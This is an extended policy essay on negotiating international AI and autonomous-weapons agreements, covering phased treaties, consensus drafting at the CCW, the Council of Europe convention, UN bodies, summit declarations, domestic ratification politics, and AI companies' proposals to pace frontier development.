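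The publishing proposal doesn't need a reply from China. The Center for American Progress points out that the United States might gain by publishing safety research even if China doesn't, since Chinese developers could use it to make their own models safer. On the harder subject of slowing down, Bessent had already said on September 8, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." An optimist could read this as setting a condition for a US pause that China is able to meet.

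Negotiators can also use information from one phase to set limits in the next. The Montreal Protocol's cuts were percentages of what each country had produced and consumed in 1986, so each new party had to report its 1986 figures within three months of joining. The United States and China would need a similar baseline, such as an agreed count of large data centres, before they could schedule percentage cuts for AI.

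An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, describes a deal that would go further than talks but stop short of a cap on capability. The two sides would promise to warn each other, accept limited monitoring, and agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what follows from one. Even without a cap, such a deal might be worth having. The article assumes that both sides already prefer some deal to none, and warns that verification cannot create that preference.

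Others think there is no time for a gentle first phase. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against an agreement that only keeps open the option of halting AI research later, because it considers the situation already out of hand and thinks it may not become clearer until it is too late. The draft does accept phasing in controls through separate treaties. It notes that nuclear controls developed this way, with the inspection agency founded in the 1950s, the Non-Proliferation Treaty in force from 1970 and START signed in 1991. That sequence took more than thirty years.

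The September arrangement currently looks like the Vienna Convention without its procedure for adopting protocols. The two governments have published nothing that obliges them to consider a further step by any date. Adding such a date would be a small commitment, and either government could still refuse a further step when the date came. But it would have to refuse openly, whereas now it can let the subject drop.

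### How much AI changes during a phase

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that continues, a first phase of two years would span about 28 points. For comparison, in Lorica's figures 22 points separate OpenAI's GPT-4o from its later reasoning model o3, and those two models need rather different safeguards. The same arithmetic works for the other periods in this section:

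| Step | Length | Rise at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of withdrawal in Finke's proposal | 4 months | About 5 |
| Ozone adjustment, from proposal to effect | At least 12 months | 14 |
| A two-year first phase | 24 months | 28 |
| Longest gap between ozone reviews | 48 months | 56 |
| First phase in Finke's proposal | 60 months | 70 |

The ozone adjustment takes at least a year because the secretariat has to circulate a proposal six months before the meeting, and the decision takes effect six months after the official notice. That is fast for diplomacy. The UN's experts on autonomous weapons have two years just to write their text. But if AI limits were adjusted on the ozone schedule, models would gain 14 points between the day somebody noticed a problem and the day the new limit applied.

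The calculation is rough because a point on the index does not always represent the same amount of danger, and the pace could change. An effective cap would also slow the rise, though better algorithms would keep it going.

Negotiators might try to allow for this by scheduling reductions in the cap. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a cap that starts at *C* would have to fall to *C*/3 after one year and *C*/9 after two to hold capability roughly steady. If the true factor is two, the cap after two years should have been *C*/4, so the scheduled cap is more than twice as strict as the parties intended. If the true factor is five, the cap should have been *C*/25, so the scheduled cap is almost three times too high. Companies would know the future caps in advance, but not how capable a model they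 could build under them.

Negotiators can let a limit change with the technology in several ways. The mildest is an automatic review, in which experts report on fixed dates and the parties then have to meet. The limit stays the same until everyone agrees to change it, so governments and companies can be almost certain what it will be, but a review may change nothing. Reviews worked for ozone partly because the parties could then hold a binding vote. Leklem and Maheshwari think AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a review every four years would come at least two cycles late.

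Delegated technical updates are faster. The parties agree on the purpose of a limit and let a technical body change the number. Under the 2025 draft agreement, emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless both Washington and Beijing approve them, so either could block a permanent change by doing nothing. Under a rule closer to the Montreal Protocol's, the change would stand unless both objected. That would keep the limit up to date, but each government would be promising to obey a number it had not seen, and a company might spend billions on a data centre that a later change prevented it from fully using.

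One way to restore some certainty is to limit how much the body may cut the cap in any year. A maximum cut of two-thirds, for example, would let companies plan for the worst case and would be enough to offset a threefold annual improvement in algorithms. If algorithms improved fivefold in a year, the parties would need an emergency meeting.

A sunset clause ends the limit on a set date unless the parties renew it. This makes a first phase easier to accept, because no government gives up its freedom permanently, and it removes rules that the technology has made useless. It also makes the future least certain. Finke warns that developers who expect a cap to lapse could prepare for a burst of training on the day it ends. Each government would fear that the other's companies were doing this, and might start preparing early itself. A short renewal period would limit the damage from an outdated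 rule but bring that fear back more often.

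## Writing a text that many states will accept

Most of the methods so far involve two or a few governments. When a hundred or more negotiate, somebody has to turn their wishes into a single text that none of them will reject. Diplomats have a standard procedure for this, and a government that knows it well can use it to remove the substance of a text without opposing its purpose.

### From mandate to adoption

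A text written by many states usually goes through six steps:

1. The states agree on a mandate, which sets the subject, the deadline, the number of meeting days and the kind of document that negotiators may write.
2. A chair, usually an ambassador whom the opposing camps can tolerate, asks delegations what they want and writes a draft.
3. Delegations put square brackets around words they don't accept and add alternatives. "States [shall] [should] test" means they disagree about whether testing is a duty or a recommendation.
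4. The chair sends the hardest brackets to informal groups, which keep no public record. A diplomat can try out a compromise there without committing a government to it.
5. Near the end, the chair combines the remaining disputes into a package, in which each camp loses some points and wins others.
6. The chair asks whether anyone objects to the whole text, and if nobody does, the states have adopted it. Adoption fixes the wording. If the text is a treaty, each state still has to ratify it.

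The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea shows how a package can win acceptance from states with different interests. Coastal states got control over fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and naval powers got a right of passage through straits. Neither group would have accepted the other's part alone. But a package can also lead a state to reject the whole text over one chapter. In 1982 the United States voted against the treaty because it disliked the rules on deep-sea mining.

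### One objection is enough

Under the consensus rule, states adopt a text only if no participating state objects. This is slightly weaker than unanimity, because a state that dislikes the text can stay silent.

The talks on autonomous weapons follow this rule. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, each of which binds only the parties that join it. The rule is more a custom than a legal requirement. According to the CCW Second Review Conference's *Final Document* (2001), the president affirmed when the parties adopted their rules of procedure that "no decisions have been taken by vote", which describes past practice but doesn't forbid a vote. However, a majority that outvoted the main military powers would probably get a protocol that those powers never joined.

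A chair can sometimes overrule a lone objector. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, Mexico's foreign minister declared a text adopted over Bolivia's protest, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto. Two years later in Doha, another chair overruled Russia in the same way. Russia retaliated in 2013 by blocking a climate committee's agenda for two weeks. A chair in an arms-control forum is unlikely to overrule Russia or the United States.

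A small model with invented numbers shows how the rule affects what a chair proposes. Five states rate texts by strictness, from 0 (no new rules) to 10 (a complete ban). Their favourite points are 1, 4, 6, 7 and 9, and each state prefers whichever outcome is nearer to its favourite. If the talks fail, the outcome is 0, so each state will accept a text up to twice as strict as its favourite. Beyond that, it would rather have no new rules.

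The first state accepts nothing above 2, so under consensus the chair can't propose more than 2, even though the other four would accept 8. If four votes out of five were enough, the chair could propose 8.

A state whose favourite is 0 would rather have a text with no content, but it sometimes lets a weak one through because being the only one to block it annoys allies and may lead the others to write a stricter treaty without that state. If avoiding those consequences is worth 1 point to the state, it will tolerate a text at 1. Campaigners try to make blocking more damaging by publishing who objected to what, while closed meetings make it less damaging.

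Consensus has serious defenders. Japan argued in 2024 that rules on autonomous weapons would work only if the countries with the advanced technology took part, and those countries attend the CCW partly because nobody can outvote them there.

### The rolling text on autonomous weapons

The CCW's parties decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts began meeting informally in 2014. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. Any party can take part in the group, despite its name. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven general principles.

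In 2023, the parties gave the group the more demanding task of formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (mandate reprinted in CCW, 2025). The experts could therefore draft possible contents without saying whether these would be legally binding.

The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, used a rolling text, a draft that the chair revises after each round to build up acceptable wording. According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, he divided the text into sections, or "boxes", and in January 2026 also held an online consultation on his changes with observers, including campaigners and states outside the convention.

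Any delegation could still reopen any line of the December 18, 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), because it begins with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The text otherwise looks nearly finished, with only one phrase still in brackets.

The draft is so clean partly because its firmest language covers things that are already illegal. Any of 128 states could veto the text, but a chair can still get agreement on restating existing law. For example, the draft prohibits autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and the laws of war have long prohibited indiscriminate weapons of any kind. The draft usually uses "should" for newer precautions, which include limiting how long and over what area a weapon operates, testing it realistically, and reducing bias in its data.

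The chair described the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that in September 2025 delegations were still debating what this meant. American military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, while the Red Cross and many governments want "meaningful human control". The chair's phrase includes both "judgement" and "control", and "context-appropriate" lets each army decide how much control a situation needs.

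The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. It differs from the December draft on several points that affect which weapons a future rule would cover.

| Point | Chair's draft, December 2025 | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the parts of a system belong together | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |
| Death | A weapon counts even if its use doesn't kill | A weapon must be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" |
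| Human choice | A weapon still counts if an operator sets the parameters of its targets | A weapon doesn't count if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing |
| Unpredictable weapons | Prohibited if their effects cannot be anticipated and limited | No agreed ban on weapons that behave unpredictably |

The chair told delegations that the new words in the first change meant the same as the old ones but avoided terms they might read differently. The lawyer Aurel Sari doubts that the meaning is the same in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A weather station that sends data to a missile battery is not functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without the station, but the two might well be "operating together". In a network where any of fifty sensors could supply the target, it may be impossible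 to tell in advance which equipment is part of the weapon. States have a legal duty to review new weapons before using them, so the new phrase could extend that duty to radars and data centres, though Sari isn't sure that anyone intended this.

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for deliberately vague wording that lets two governments that disagree accept the same sentence. Whoever has to apply the sentence must then deal with the disagreement.

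In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report understated the group's progress, but still considered the report a good enough basis for a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross was less satisfied. It asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and for a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026).

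### What Washington and Moscow wanted

At their review conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, the parties had to decide what the experts should do next. The table uses the summary in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), an article based on a close reading of the official papers by the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
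|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states led by Austria and Brazil, among others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature is open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American working paper of November 4 argued that a non-binding text would be easier to revise as technology and military practice changed, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

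The point about revision is reasonable, although the ozone treaties show that binding limits can change quickly if the parties plan for it. The point about speed is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The United States wanted five years for the work, with a report in 2031, so its supposedly quick option would have come later than the treaty its opponents proposed.

Russia holds that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) adds that Russia cited its own earlier paper, in which it wanted the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia questioned whether to negotiate at all, while the United States would accept some kind of new document.

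On October 29, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to begin negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The vote overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution did not specify that the instrument should be binding. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) found that the number of states ready to negotiate from the experts' text had grown from 42 to more than 70 in a year.

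A chair who expects objections from the strongest delegations makes some concessions to them in advance. The committee chair, Elmer Schialer of Peru, had weakened the majority's position before the conference began. The seven states wanted a draft protocol in 2027. Schialer's proposal of October 23 gave negotiators until 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

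### The night of November 20

The conference lost its first day to a dispute over who could speak. Russia objected to the usual practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak and blocked the agenda, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They cancelled some formal meetings and negotiated in private.

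*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest public account of what followed. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account comes from hallway conversations. Diplomats also told Reuters that the last hours were taken up by a handful of words, so the outline of his account is probably right.

By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal were in brackets. The text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new version proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night the majority gave up, in turn, a protocol, an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

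At about two in the morning, the draft mandate on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions had gone. The head of the Russian delegation is said to have told others that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing any negotiations. That may have been true, but it is also a useful thing to say late at night because it leaves the other delegations with nobody to persuade.

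The conference ended on November 21. The experts will meet for ten days in 2027, starting on March 1, and for another ten in 2028. They will then recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. They also have to agree on that recommendation by consensus.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, told reporters that diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results", according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief spoke of a glass half full or half empty in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new mandate is some progress because it covers the text itself, while the previous one covered only elements of a text. But states did not quite agree to negotiate, and the countries that object to binding rules can object again in 2028 as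 easily as before.

Løvold concludes that states serious about autonomous weapons must now go elsewhere. Campaigners reached the same conclusion about landmines thirty years ago.

### How the landmine ban left the room

In May 1996 a CCW conference finished a revised protocol on mines. The protocol required anti-personnel mines to be detectable and many of them to destroy or deactivate themselves, but it did not ban them. Canada invited supporters of a ban to Ottawa that October, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the other governments by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated.

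Austria drafted the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Governments had to endorse the aim of a ban before they could join the negotiations, so the participants had already agreed on the goal. At the final conference in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text. The United States joined late and asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and the right to keep some mixed mine systems. If the rules had required consensus, the other governments would have had to accept much of this or end the conference without a treaty. They refused, the United States withdrew its proposals, and 122 governments signed the treaty in December.

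The two mine agreements entered into force within three months of each other, in December 1998 and March 1999, so they make a fair comparison.

| | Revised CCW protocol | Mine ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Restricts anti-personnel mines | Bans them completely |
| How states adopted it | Consensus | A majority would have been enough |
| Russia, China, India, Pakistan and the United States | All joined | None joined |
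| Main weakness | Permits most of what large armies wanted to do | Does not bind the largest owners of mines |

Supporters gained a clear rule by leaving. The parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, legal trade has almost ended, and recorded annual casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. Some governments outside the treaty also bought and used fewer mines, which suggests that the ban made the weapon embarrassing even for them.

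The disadvantage of giving up mines became clearer when Russia invaded Ukraine and laid them on a huge scale. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the mine ban treaty. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and their governments decided they could no longer go without a weapon that a hostile neighbour was using.

The same problem would come sooner with autonomous weapons. Nihon Jiji Shimbun points out that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan but not its neighbours. Mines were also cheap and old, and the strongest armies were losing interest in them, whereas those armies regard autonomy as the future of war. An inspector can recognise a mine by sight, but engineers can enable a remotely piloted drone to choose its own targets by changing its software, and an inspector looking at the drone would see no difference.

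Supporters of leaving reasonably reply that waiting for consensus gives those states the same freedom and produces no rule at all. A treaty among willing states could at least ban autonomous weapons that target people, and arms companies that sell to many countries might prefer to follow it. The CCW's own best precedent is its ban on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995 before any army had used them widely. Few armies yet rely on fully autonomous weapons, so members would give up the least if they adopted a ban early.

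States can also move a text from a consensus forum to one that votes. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. That worked because negotiators had finished the text. The Geneva talks will have no text to move until 2028, which may be one reason for supporters of a treaty to keep taking part.

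### Exemptions in the Council of Europe convention

A chair can also win signatures by leaving things out of the text. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that mostly works on human rights, negotiated its AI convention from 2022 to 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part as observers, and the Europeans were keen for them to sign. At the United States' request, the negotiators moved the drafting into a closed group of governments in early 2023, excluding the campaigners who had been attending.

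The main dispute was over companies. The EU and most campaigners wanted the same duties for governments and businesses, while the United States wanted a treaty about governments' own use of AI. The final text fully covers public authorities and companies working for them. For all other companies, each state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures" and declaring what these are.

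Under that option, two countries can both comply fully even if one regulates its AI developers and the other only publishes guidance for them. Because private companies build nearly all frontier models, any country can use the option to avoid most of the convention's effect on those models.

The convention has further exemptions. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though it must still respect international law. The convention also doesn't cover national defence, over which the Council of Europe has no authority, or most research on systems not yet in use. Governments were unlikely to let a human-rights body examine their intelligence services, but the exemptions exclude the subjects that Washington and Beijing are now trying to discuss.

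These concessions won signatures, but so far nothing more. The United States and Britain were among the first to sign, in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed. Only the EU had ratified by late October 2026, and it had not needed the option on companies because its AI Act already regulates them. The text is therefore weaker because of concessions to a government that later lost interest in it.

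Defenders of the convention can answer that general principles gain force over time. Parties will have to report on what they have done, and a government that chose "other appropriate measures" will have to describe them to the other parties. The European Convention on Human Rights began in 1950 with optional clauses that every member eventually had to accept, though unlike the newer convention, it had a court.

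### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Most of the weakening at the United Nations happened before the General Assembly saw a draft. In September 2024, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General recommended seven new arrangements for AI: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a data framework, and an AI office in the UN secretariat. Governments agreed that month to create the panel and the dialogue, but promised only to discuss or explore most of the others.

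Costa Rica and Spain then led the drafting of the resolution that set up the two bodies, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote in August 2025. The resolution limits both bodies in ways that reflect governments' worries. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. The panel may assess existing research but has no mandate to do its own. Its yearly summary must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. Both bodies may deal only with non-military AI.

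The resolution scheduled the Dialogue's first session for July 2026 in Geneva, alongside an annual UN technology summit, and the next for 2027 in New York. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its two chairs. This avoids the consensus rule, because delegations don't have to approve the summary and therefore can't bracket wording they dispute, but it also doesn't commit them to anything.

Unlike the CCW, the General Assembly can act over a single state's objection. In February 2026 it voted on the appointment of the panel's members. The United States, which had let the resolution pass, called the panel an overreach and voted against the list. Only Paraguay joined it, and 117 countries voted in favour. The panel went ahead without American support, but it will need information about frontier models that mostly belongs to American companies.

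The AI panel is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line and by consensus. This process takes days and blunts some sentences, but it makes the findings hard for any government to disown later. The AI panel's experts don't need this approval, so they can publish faster and more frankly, but governments will find it easier to ignore their findings.

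### Refusals in Paris and signatures in New Delhi

Summit declarations have the weakest legal form of all, and the hosts often want as many countries as possible to endorse them before the summit ends. The 2023 Bletchley declaration, which both the United States and China supported, was short and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

In Paris in February 2025, France offered a broader statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About sixty countries signed, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. The United States thought the text went too far towards governance, and Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Britain officially objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security,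 though some observers suspected that London mainly wanted to stay close to Washington.

A year later in New Delhi, more than eighty countries endorsed the Indian host's declaration, including China and, this time, the United States and Britain. The text dealt mostly with access to AI, skills and economic growth, and described its new schemes as voluntary. American officials could sign it and still reject global governance of AI outright at the same summit.

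A summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, that same month produced a declaration setting out principles such as human responsibility for weapons and proper testing. Only about 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, and the United States and China did not. These cases differ in many ways besides their wording, so they prove little on their own. But both powers signed the other document, which placed lighter demands on armies and developers, and a host who wants both to sign will notice that.

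A declaration that demands little can still be useful. The Bletchley Declaration led to an international scientific report on AI safety and helped to justify the government institutes that now test models. The text required neither, but officials who already wanted them could cite it in support.

### Global governance and its opponents

The United States objects to more than particular texts. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has rejected attempts to build "a globalist scheme of control" over AI, and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern the technology, Stan reported.

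This is partly a fear of being outvoted. American companies lead the field, so in a body where each country has one vote, most members would be writing rules for another country's industry. The administration also worries that China would shape those rules, or that other governments would use them to justify censorship. These risks are real in a forum with power over companies, but much smaller in a panel that may only summarise research. The United States still voted against the panel's members, which suggests that it objects to the direction of international AI governance as well as to the powers such bodies might have.

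Beijing takes nearly the opposite position in public. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, at its Shanghai conference in July 2026. The article also quoted a Chinese columnist who said that Beijing wanted a fairer voice in setting the rules.

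Wide membership has few drawbacks for China and many benefits. Developing countries want cheap models and training, which Chinese companies can supply, and many of them dislike American export controls. But China's support for a large forum doesn't mean it will accept limits there. It abstained in October's vote on autonomous weapons. It has told the Geneva experts that it favours banning some of these weapons, but only lethal systems that nobody can switch off and that change their own behaviour, which hardly any army would want.

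### How many states does an agreement need?

Simple arithmetic supports Lewis's view that each extra participant makes agreement harder. If each state had a 98% chance of accepting a text, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all of them accepted it would be 96% for two states and about 8% for the 128 parties to the CCW.

Unlike in this arithmetic, states' real decisions aren't independent, and agreement depends more on which states object than on how many take part. In Geneva about a hundred states were ready to go further, and a few large ones stopped them. A forum of ten countries that included the United States and Russia might have failed in the same way. Making the group smaller helps only if the objecting states leave, and for frontier AI the most reluctant government is also the one whose companies matter most.

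Small groups have other advantages. Two governments can discuss secret test results that they would never show to 128, and they can finish before the technology changes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions on nuclear exports, began with seven governments meeting privately in London after India's nuclear test of 1974 and later grew to 48. India and others called it a cartel, but its rules had an effect because the first members controlled most of the trade.

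Wider membership is most justified where countries outside the agreement could undo it. If the United States and China limited large training runs, a company might build its data centre in a third country. Any limit on hardware would depend on equipment, chips and memory made by Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies. Governments will also be slower to enforce a rule they had no part in writing. Most victims of an AI incident may live in countries that build no frontier models.

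So the two powers alone could write the first rule on training or testing and let others join later, with trade conditions like those in the ozone protocol to discourage countries from staying out. Warnings about criminals with a stolen model should go to every country from the start, since no government has much reason to object to being warned. Dozens of countries can already build or buy autonomous weapons, so an agreement between two states on those would cover too little. Supporters of an agreement have until 2028 to decide whether they prefer a weak text with the military powers or a strong one without them.

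## Winning consent at home: legislatures and companies

After negotiators agree on a text, each government has to get it approved and carried out at home. Agreements often stall at this stage, as the Council of Europe's AI convention has so far. Experienced negotiators therefore start bargaining at home long before the international talks end.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A negotiator bargains with a foreign counterpart and, at the same time, with the people at home whose consent the deal needs. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the deals that those people would approve. Two countries can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

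American treaties need the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, but a deal can also depend on organizations that have no vote. A ministry that would have to carry out a promise, or a company that would have to admit inspectors, can ruin the deal by refusing to cooperate.

The earlier example of joint tests for new models shows how a win-set affects bargaining. A wait of *d* days was worth 70 − *d* points to state A and 20 + *d* to state B, and they expected 40 and 30 points without a rule. Both governments therefore gained from any wait between 10 and 30 days. Suppose A's legislature must now approve the rule, and the two sides always settle halfway between the shortest and longest waits they could both accept.

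| Longest wait A's legislature will approve | Possible deals | Agreed wait | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10–30 days | 20 days | 50 | 40 |
| 20 days | 10–20 days | 15 days | 55 | 35 |
| 12 days | 10–12 days | 11 days | 59 | 31 |
| 8 days | None | None | 40 | 30 |

A stricter legislature helps A's government only up to a point. With a limit of 12 days, A's negotiator can truthfully say that anything longer would fail at home, and B accepts 11 days because that is still slightly better for it than no deal. With a limit of 8 days, the negotiator can truthfully make the same argument, but the talks end without a deal. A's government then gets 40 points, although it would have accepted a 20-day wait worth 50.

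Negotiators therefore have a reason to exaggerate their trouble at home. If A's legislature would accept 20 days, A gains 4 points by persuading B that the limit is 12. But if A claims a limit of 8, it loses a deal that both sides wanted.

A negotiator who claims to have weak support at home also gives the other side a reason to doubt that the deal will take effect. Woodrow Wilson helped write the Covenant of the League of Nations in 1919, but the Senate refused to let the United States join. Putnam calls this kind of failure involuntary defection, because the leader meant to keep the promise but could not. The other government may have trouble telling it from bad faith.

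Foreign demands can help a leader at home. Putnam's main case is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise. Some officials in each government already wanted the step foreigners were asking for, and the summit helped them win the argument. A Chinese or American official who wants stricter rules for AI developers at home might use a foreign request in the same way.

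### What New START cost

The Obama administration widened its win-set for New START by promising money for the ageing laboratories and factories that maintain US warheads. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed the treaty in April 2010. It needed 67 votes if every senator voted, and the Democrats and their allies had 58 by the time of the vote. Jon Kyl, the Republicans' second-ranking senator, argued that the country should not cut its arsenal without renewing these facilities.

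In November the administration raised its planned ten-year spending on that complex from about $80 billion to about $85 billion, including an extra $4.1 billion in the first five years. The Senate approved the treaty on December 22 by 71 votes to 26. Thirteen Republicans voted in favour, but Kyl still voted against it. The administration had hurried because Republicans had gained seats in the November election, and from January it would have needed at least 14 Republican votes instead of 9.

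Officials wanted much of this spending regardless of the treaty, so it was an easy concession. But the promise depended on future budgets, and Congress gave the complex about $400 million less than the administration requested for 2012. Some supporters of disarmament also disliked accepting a long programme to renew warheads in exchange for a modest cut in their number.

A president seeking votes for a limit on AI training might face a similar demand, perhaps for more military AI or more government computing power. Granting it could undo part of what the limit achieved. Money for securing model weights or for government testers would be a better concession, because it would also make the agreement easier to keep.

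### How chemical companies came to accept inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed the consent of the chemical industry as well as legislatures. Chemicals used in pesticides, plastics and pen ink can also be used to make nerve agents or mustard gas, so the negotiators wanted inspectors to visit ordinary factories. The companies feared that inspectors would pass their formulas and production methods to competitors.

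From the late 1980s, governments and companies held trial inspections at working chemical plants. These showed which records and samples inspectors needed, and which requests would expose trade secrets without helping to detect weapons. Industry representatives met negotiators at a conference in Canberra in 1989 and advised them on the rules over the following years. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidential information. During a challenge inspection, a plant may cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to whether banned or controlled chemicals are present.

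American chemical companies then lobbied the Senate to approve the convention. Its members would restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that had not joined, and the industry's association warned that this could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

Winning consent at home also weakened the convention's inspections. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Other governments could point to these exceptions when they wanted their own.

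AI developers could start trial inspections before any treaty exists. Some already host outside evaluators, who could record what they needed to see and what else they learned. But the chemical companies had less to lose, because they were not selling nerve gas and a ban left their ordinary business intact. A limit on frontier models would restrict what AI developers sell, and unlike DuPont, they have no substitute to offer.

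### What AI companies and their staff have asked for

Unlike the missiles in earlier arms talks, frontier models belong to private companies, which also hold most of the test results and much of the expertise. An American negotiator cannot easily judge a proposed limit without advice from the companies it would bind.

On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter asking the US for a way to pace AI. It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). More than 1,300 people had signed by September, when the Center for American Progress noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed the letter. The signers include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic.

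The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but it does not define those tools or call for a slowdown. This vagueness probably helped to attract signatures, since people who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree that the option should exist. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the companies to start designing such tools before the government gets involved.

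In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside each company, joint work by democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety. At the end of November, he followed this with an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

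The investor and commentator Michael Parekh explains the details in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Companies would have to assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, before any release. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a training run as well as a release. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could mostly go further. VandeHei and Allen report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that the speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

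Amodei had considered limiting the computing power companies use for research that makes models more capable. He now prefers to block models that reach a given level of capability without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh points out that this approach also threatens chip sales less directly than a cap on computing power would. It might therefore meet less resistance in Washington, but it would be harder to turn into an agreement with China, since counting chips is easier for a foreign inspector than measuring dangerous abilities.

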